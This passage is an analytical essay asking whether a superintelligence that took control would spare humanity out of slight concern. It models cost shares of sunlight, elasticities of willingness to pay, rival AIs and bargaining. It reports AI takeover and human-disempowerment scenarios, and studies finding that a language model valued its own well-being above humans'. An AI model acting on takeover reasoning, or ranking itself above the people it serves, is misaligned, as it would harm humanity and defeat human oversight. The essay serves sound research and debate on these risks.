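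Suppose the cost is a constant share k of the agent's resources, so that F = kR. The logarithmic agent pays if k is below about 0.001, and getting richer no longer affects its choice. The linear agent pays only while kR is below $1 million. If k is one in a million, it stops paying once its resources pass $1 trillion. It would then clear a forest it had protected when it was poorer, even though its values hadn't changed.

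*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) estimates k. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The logarithmic agent would accept a loss two million times as large, but the linear agent would refuse to leave the gap once it had more than about $2.2 quadrillion.

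Yudkowsky compares the request to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. The comparison is weaker than it looks because giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion, so Arnault has to refuse nearly all of them even if he is generous. It does show that a small request competes with other small requests for the same resources. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes worried that an AI might care equally about a vast number of things. If the logarithmic agent divided its weight of 0.001 equally among a million causes, each would get a billionth of its resources. That is about twice what Earth's sunlight requires, but with a thousand times as many causes, each share would be far too small.

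### Satiable and unbounded aims

An aim is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it completely or almost completely, as with wanting enough oxygen to breathe. According to the supplement, an agent with many satiable aims and a single insatiable one is insatiable overall, because it will always have a use for more resources. Even an agent that only wanted one car to be red could spend the rest of the universe's resources on becoming slightly surer that the car was red and on preventing anyone from repainting it.

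This is true, but an insatiable agent may still leave something for others. The logarithmic agent is insatiable, and it spends 0.1 per cent on others at every level of wealth. The share depends on how much good the last unit of spending does. Suppose doubling the spending on the car halves the remaining doubt about its colour, so that the agent's other aims are worth 1 − 1/(R − c). If the agent has a million units and logarithmic concern for others with e = 0.001, it keeps about 31,000 units for the car and spends the other 97 per cent on others. It would spend everything on extra certainty only if it didn't care about others at all.

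Even one linear aim makes an agent much more dangerous to others. The agent soon satisfies its aims that have diminishing returns, then spends everything else on the linear one. In one of Forethought's examples, a person values their own basic needs with steeply diminishing returns. They also value simulations of themselves linearly and, at a far lower rate, a good that everyone shares. Given $100 trillion, this person spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on the simulations.

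Forethought gives several reasons why linear aims may come to matter most. People with such aims should be more willing to take risks for a larger prize, so they could end up owning nearly everything. For example, they might trade safe resources near Earth for distant ones that someone may already occupy. Also, if someone values the total amount of good in a very large universe, they can change only a tiny part of that total, and over such a small range even a value with diminishing returns is almost linear. But this last reason also applies to concern for others, so it is no reason to expect selfish aims to be linear and kind ones to have diminishing returns.

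When one party's aims are linear in resources and the other's are satiable, a very unequal split can nearly satisfy both. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider giving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and 99.99 per cent to digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. This split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything, by a standard that adds up well-being. It may also be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, by an ordinary human standard, because the total resources would be so large.

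It is an attractive bargain for parties who don't yet know which of them will hold power, or which standard is correct. Once a linear agent has all the power, though, the bargain only reduces its share from 100 per cent to 99.99. With e = 0.001 and V = 1, it would give up the 0.01 per cent only while it had less than about $10 billion. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the same idea in the other direction, arguing that developers should consider giving AI systems the unintended things they want when little would be lost by doing so, because refusing would make adversaries of them needlessly.

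### Which agent people resemble

People asked about saving one species are valuing a fixed good, as in the all-or-nothing case. A logarithmic agent would pay at most a constant share of its resources for such a good, which means its willingness to pay has an income elasticity of 1. A linear agent would pay at most a constant sum, which is an elasticity of 0. People's elasticity is about 0.6.

At that elasticity, a person who gets rich enough will pay any fixed cost, but if the cost rises in proportion to their wealth, they will eventually stop paying it. When their resources grow a thousandfold, so does the cost, but their willingness to pay grows only 63-fold. Someone who would at first have paid up to 16 times the cost is then only just willing to pay it.

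Forethought suggests that people today behave more like the agent that spends a fixed share, because they rarely give more after learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar. But this evidence is about how giving responds to price, and it can't distinguish the top two rows of the table. If helping costs p per unit, the value of spending c is e ln(c/p) = e ln c − e ln p. The price only subtracts a constant, so neither agent changes what it spends when the price changes.

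Budgets are a rough guide to the size of e. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective altruism and the human mind*, put yearly donations in the United States at $500 billion, about 2 per cent of national output. The $834.8 million that agencies spent on listed species in 2022 is about a six-hundredth of that, or 0.003 per cent of output. Since 2017, the Fish and Wildlife Service's main account for this work has shrunk after inflation, while the economy has grown. That looks more like a fixed sum than a fixed share of output, although one account over a few years reflects Congress's decisions as much as what people want.

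Cost also matters. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects AI systems to keep humans alive on a tiny share of resources, argues that the species now at risk are either costly to preserve or in trouble that is hard to notice. The spotted owl is an example of the first kind and the Bramble Cay melomys of the second. Under the model, almost any positive e would have paid for saving the melomys. But the model leaves out the effort of noticing a cheap opportunity and acting on it. Greenblatt thinks this effort is why people and organisations hardly ever look after their smallest priorities well.

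### A token number

The flat response to numbers tells us about the shape of people's concern. Suppose an agent would pay $1 million to save 1,000 cranes and has a scope elasticity of 0.15, in the middle of the range that contains the median survey:

WTP(n) = $1 million × (n / 1,000)^0.15

If each crane costs $100 to save, the agent keeps adding cranes until the next one is worth less than $100 to it. It stops at about 1,600, having spent $161,000, although it would have paid up to $1.07 million for them. Scope insensitivity makes the agent's concern cheap to satisfy, but it also leaves the other cranes unprotected. Saving 100,000 would cost $10 million, and the agent would pay only $2 million. With an elasticity of 1, the agent would value each crane at $1,000 and have reason to save them all.

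Now make the agent a thousand times richer, with an income elasticity of 0.6:

| | Cranes it chooses to save |
|---|---|
| Original wealth, $100 a crane | 1,600 |
| A thousand times richer, $100 a crane | 211,000 |
| A thousand times richer, $100,000 a crane | 62 |

A rich agent whose willingness to pay rises only slightly with the number of animals saved can still save a great many, as long as the cost per animal stays low. If the cost per animal rises as fast as the agent's wealth, the agent saves fewer than it did when it was poor.

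The figure of 211,000 assumes that each additional crane adds at least a little value, however many there already are. If the agent's concern has a ceiling, as persistence value does, the agent stops at a few thousand cranes no matter how rich it is or how little the next one costs. Survey results don't distinguish between these two kinds of agent, because most surveys compare only two or three quantities.

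The few survivors might still do well. Slovic observes that people make great efforts to help a single victim but grow numb when the same victim is "one of many". A very rich agent with that sort of concern could name sixty cranes and provide them with a heated marsh and a full-time vet, while draining the wetlands where the other cranes lived.

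## Whether a superintelligence with slight concern for humans would keep them

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might treat humans as that rich agent treats cranes. People who expect humanity to survive an AI takeover often argue from the way humans treat other species:

1. Humans care slightly about other species and preserve some of them at a cost.
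2. A superintelligence might likewise come to care slightly about humans.
3. Keeping humanity would take only a tiny share of its resources.
4. An agent that cares slightly about something will give up a tiny share of its resources for it.
5. So a superintelligence would probably keep humanity.

Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI pursue the goals people intend, defended the second step in an online exchange with Nate Soares in 2023. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he objected that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky were too confident that everyone would die. They are no less confident in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an answer on the book's website, they accept that survival is possible but call extinction "overwhelmingly more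 likely".

### What people do for weaker creatures

Christiano guessed that humans together would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. American agencies spent about thirty millionths of national output on listed species in 2022, which supports a figure of that size, but the money went to keeping species in existence. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether the cows now alive get what they want. A country can pay to prevent an extinction without caring much how the surviving animals fare.

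Humans' treatment of farmed animals is a discouraging precedent. They slaughter more than 70 billion a year, according to Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) in *Speciesism in AI*. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that farm animals suffer because people get something valuable from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no such reason to mistreat them. This is a fair point, but usefulness also keeps animals alive. Soares noted that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining ones are around because some people like them.

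Human concern is also selective. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another of the book's online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out largely unnoticed, and that some would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Surveys show the same preference for charismatic animals. An AI with a similar drive would preserve whatever appealed to it, which might or might not include humans.

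Most extinctions are side effects of other things people do. The Bramble Cay melomys died out largely because hardly anyone was paying attention, and a superintelligence is unlikely to overlook humanity in the same way. It would know how its projects would affect people, so going ahead with them would be a choice. The northern spotted owl is a more worrying precedent, because people knew about the owl and still wanted to cut down the trees it lived in.

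### Where slight concern could come from

Evolution did not select people for kindness to cranes, yet many people are slightly kind to them. Christiano argued that humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, so this kindness should count as some evidence about AI. Human preferences are varied and messy, and an AI's may be too. The more varied they are, the more likely it is that some small part of them favours weaker creatures. Devoting a millionth of one's resources to kindness is hardly a handicap, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove that preference.

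Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of favours and kinship, and understood other people partly by empathy. An AI built completely differently would not share this history. Christiano replied that if ten unrelated things made humans kinder, other kinds of mind would probably have ten influences of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn from human writing, and developers reward them for seeming kind.

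He did find one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings mostly before humans were very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness ever became a serious liability in training, further training would eventually remove it.

Christiano is right that an outcome can have many contributing causes without being rare, but a single example can't show that the outcome is common. The example mainly counts against near-certainty, including the 90 per cent confidence he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness.

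The two of them also reject the idea that a partly successful attempt to give an AI human values would give it all of them at low strength. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. Such an AI might repeat the same "best" day for ever. The allocation model in the previous section assumed that the agent cared about the right thing. If an AI has only fragments of human values, we can't tell from their weight alone what it would spend the money on.

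### How language models rank lives

Unlike human concern for cranes, an AI's values come from training that people control, and researchers can already examine the results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter whichever option it labels. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more reliably the model prefers that outcome to others. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

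To compare lives, the researchers varied the number saved, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The curve often fitted very well. It implies that each doubling of the quantity adds the same value, so saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 matters no more than saving two instead of one. The researchers compared the curves and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

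Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, using outcomes that included numbers of people or animals saved. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, the estimated utility was 2.27 for saving two humans and 2.91 for saving 60. For Qwen3.6 Plus, a larger model, it was −2.49 for saving one cockroach and −1.94 for saving 60. In both cases the larger number had the higher utility, but the scale has no natural unit, so a scope elasticity can't be calculated from these figures. On average, the estimated utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices.

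The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for a highly ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 77 per cent of the time, showing that the models were capable of doing better.

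This resembles the gap between what people say they would pay to save a species and what they actually pay. Outcomes can still affect a model's work, as the models did worse when winning would fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor. But a model that ranks human lives highly in a questionnaire may be unwilling to give anything up for them.

Jotautaitė and colleagues compared seven models with people on a dilemma about two sinking boats, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between species, and they tended to save a more mentally capable animal over a less capable human. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models value mental capacity rather than species, but warn that the questions may have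 been in the models' training data. If that interpretation is right, a superintelligence with such values would rank other AI systems far above people.

Images can weaken a model's response to numbers, much as photographs of pandas did with students. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that favoured saving more lives when a dilemma was in text but nearly stopped responding to the numbers when it was in a picture. One of Google's Gemini models mostly did not show this effect. The others may have shown it because they are bad at counting people in pictures.

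Developers can change these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Public concern for species such as earwigs can't be changed that quickly. However, Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that changing a model's questionnaire choices may not change the goals it works towards.

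### Concern that misses what people want

Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people could well have an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would find the right way. He called Christiano's idea "pseudokindness" to distinguish it from kindness in the ordinary sense, and argued that the term covers many kinds of concern, most of which would turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant every wish within a budget, so that only the most careful people avoided ruining themselves, or it might satisfy a baby's current preferences without ever letting the baby grow up.

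On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate other possibilities, which they don't offer as predictions. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness already guards against such mistakes. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. Anyone who consulted humans would learn that they don't want to be killed. Soares partly conceded and came to think it more likely that an AI would keep existing people but change them in some way it preferred, though he committed only to a chance of "at least 1 in 1000".

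Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people with unlimited technology would leave the flies as they are, and suggest that an AI might similarly edit loneliness or music out of humans.

In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also worried that an AI's idea of kindness might change as it learned more, just as people who stop believing in gods stop giving them any consideration. The AI might conclude that beings alive today deserve no more consideration than better ones it could create. Christiano thought most humans would reject that conclusion however long they reflected, but an AI might reflect differently.

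An AI like Ruth, who enjoys knowing that cranes exist, might settle for a few humans in a display. One like Daniel, who thinks extinction is wrong, would keep the species going but might not mind how people lived. Only an AI like Maya, who cares how the cranes fare, would have a reason to ask people what they want and act on the answer. Humans can answer that question and cranes can't, so the right kind of help is easier to identify for humans, but that doesn't make an AI more likely to want to give it. Christiano's argument depends on Maya's kind of concern, and conservation is better evidence for Daniel's.

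### The price of sunlight

The third step is about cost. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for it in its solar collectors. The share of the Sun's energy lost through that gap depends on Earth's radius, r, and its distance from the Sun, d, both in metres:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains that he meant the comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 only as a reply to people who thought the solar system was so large that an AI would leave Earth alone even if it cared nothing for humans. His point is that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The comparison therefore supports the claim that an AI would need some concern for humans to spare Earth, but doesn't show that slight concern would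 be too little.

Soares makes a similar point in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, with a parable about an agent that wants only titanium cubes. The agent would find humans single-minded because they would never set aside a galaxy for titanium cubes, however many galaxies they settled. Being rich doesn't make an agent spend anything on what it doesn't value at all.

An AI's goals might also require very little energy. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI went off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Competition between developers would therefore tend to produce AIs that pursue their goals harder.

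### From one household to the Sun

The fourth step is that slight concern would be enough for a superintelligence to give up so little sunlight. A household that earns $60,000 and would pay $30 a year to keep a species alive would give up 5 × 10⁻⁴ of its income, about a million times the share of sunlight that Earth needs. If a superintelligence would give up the same share for humanity, it would leave the gap.

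But people tend to offer a smaller share as they get richer. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the average person uses about 2,400 watts for all purposes, so an agent with the whole Sun would be roughly 10²³ times as rich in energy. If ξ is the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the share it offers is:

5 × 10⁻⁴ × (10²³)^(ξ − 1)

| Income elasticity | Share offered | Compared with the cost |
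|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1/1,400 |
| 0.74 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About equal |
| 0.8 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 28 times |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 million times |

The break-even elasticity is about 0.74. At 0.6 the agent lets Earth freeze, while at 0.8 it leaves the gap and would be willing to leave 27 more like it. The main estimate by Drupp and colleagues, 0.59, and its whole confidence interval are below the break-even point. Their estimate for biodiversity, 0.77, is just above it, with a confidence interval that extends well to either side.

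This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data and applies elasticities measured in humans to an AI. With the elasticity of 1.135 that Conte and colleagues found for critically endangered species, the agent would give up 64 per cent of the Sun's output for humanity, which is not credible. The calculation shows only that the result depends heavily on the AI's elasticity, which nobody has measured.

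The answer can also depend on whether a superintelligence is more like one household grown enormously rich or a whole civilisation. If we scale up from the energy use of all humanity instead of one person's, the Sun's output is only about 2 × 10¹³ times as large, and the break-even elasticity falls to 0.55. At an elasticity of 0.6, the agent would then offer about five times what the sunlight costs.

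### The early years, and rivals

The sunlight that reaches Earth would be a tiny share of an AI's resources only after the AI had captured the rest of the Sun's output. At first, nearly all the energy and materials within its reach would be on Earth, so sparing the planet could mean giving up a large part of them. An impatient AI might use Earth's resources rather than wait until it could get more from space.

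Soares argued that a completely indifferent AI would have reasons to kill people before it reached the Sun. Living things contain energy that it could burn, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that competed with it. Killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Cranes pose no such threat to people, so wolves are a closer comparison. People wiped out wolves across most of the United States because they killed livestock.

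*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* responds that an AI with an overwhelming advantage would need few resources to contain any danger from humans, so even a slight preference for their survival would be enough. People would live on, perhaps very comfortably, but would never regain control. The argument is strongest for the period after the AI has gained that advantage. One commenter worried that an AI in a hurry might take the biosphere first. The least resource-intensive way to preserve humanity might then be to record everyone's brain and recreate them later, or to restart the species from genetic data, which many people would consider death.

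Competition between AI systems is another threat, because systems that devoted no resources to humans could outgrow those that did and take over. The difference in growth would be tiny, though. Growing from one person's energy use to the Sun's output takes about 76 doublings, and an AI that diverted a millionth of its investment to humans throughout would finish only about 0.005 per cent smaller than a rival that diverted nothing. It could also do nothing for humans until it was secure and provide for their welfare afterwards.

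The objection is stronger if protecting people takes much more than a millionth of an AI's resources. AI systems racing to expand might produce enough waste heat to boil the oceans, and each would then have to build huge shelters to keep humans alive. If an AI waited until the race was over to help, there might be nobody left. The outcome depends largely on whether the rivals could agree to stop before they produced that much heat.

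### What humans could bargain with

Cranes can't threaten anyone or offer to work. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether bargaining could protect humans from an AI that gave their welfare no weight at all. In the basic model, the AI would like to steal what it wants but prefers trading to being punished. If punishing a theft costs humans less than putting up with it, they will punish, so the AI trades. Thompson then makes the humans weaker:

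- If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival one, taking everything would drive them away and cost it future income.
- If they can't leave, a patient AI will take part of what they produce each year, because taking everything would leave it less to take later.
- If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI then has to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal.

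Humans do worse in each successive case, but they survive. Their survival depends on their output being worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the land and energy that support them. Economists often note that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that this principle assumes both parties go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but feeding them was not always profitable. Similarly, if a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and the AI could use the sunlight and land that keep the person alive to produce goods worth $50 a day, it gains $40 a day by getting rid of the person.

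Bargaining is therefore most promising early, while AI systems still need people or have something to fear from them. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that developers should make AI systems very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and set up institutions that let humans and AI systems make contracts both sides trust. A risk-averse AI should prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking everything.

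### How many people, and in what condition

An AI could keep humanity and still treat people badly. Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers might be able to build a superintelligence that doubts its own judgment, acts cautiously and seeks others' agreement before making large changes. Schwitzgebel also imagines one inspired by Daoism that would view humans as a nature lover views wild animals, and let nature take its "sometimes painful course". A nature lover doesn't usually treat a sick wolf, so such an AI might leave people to their diseases. A commenter objected that this attitude would also allow it to experiment on people or "manage" them, and preferred an AI that had to deal with humans as members of the same society.

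An AI might value humans only as part of its history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could then keep preserved brains or a digital record instead of living people. The most plausible way they see for humans to live on is for aliens to buy such a record one day and run copies of the people in it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

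Even an AI that wanted living humans could save a great deal by not preserving Earth as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The household calculation gives a different break-even elasticity for each way of keeping humanity:

| What the AI keeps | Share of the Sun's output | Break-even elasticity |
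|---|---|---|
| Earth in full sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.74 |
| Eight billion people at 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.51 |
| 4,200 people at 100 watts each | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.23 |

The figure of 4,200 is Traill and co-authors' median estimate of the smallest viable animal population. The lower two rows count only the energy people's bodies use, but growing food and maintaining a habitat would take far more. If supporting a person took a thousand times as much energy, the break-even elasticity for eight billion people would rise to 0.64. An agent with an elasticity of 0.6 would then still support a few thousand people, but not all eight billion.

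Scope insensitivity makes the small population more likely. At a scope elasticity of 0.15, an AI would value eight billion people only about nine times as much as 4,200 people, although the larger population would need nearly two million times as much energy. The AI would have a strong reason to keep the first few thousand people and hardly any to keep the rest, unless it also cared that each of them wanted to go on living.
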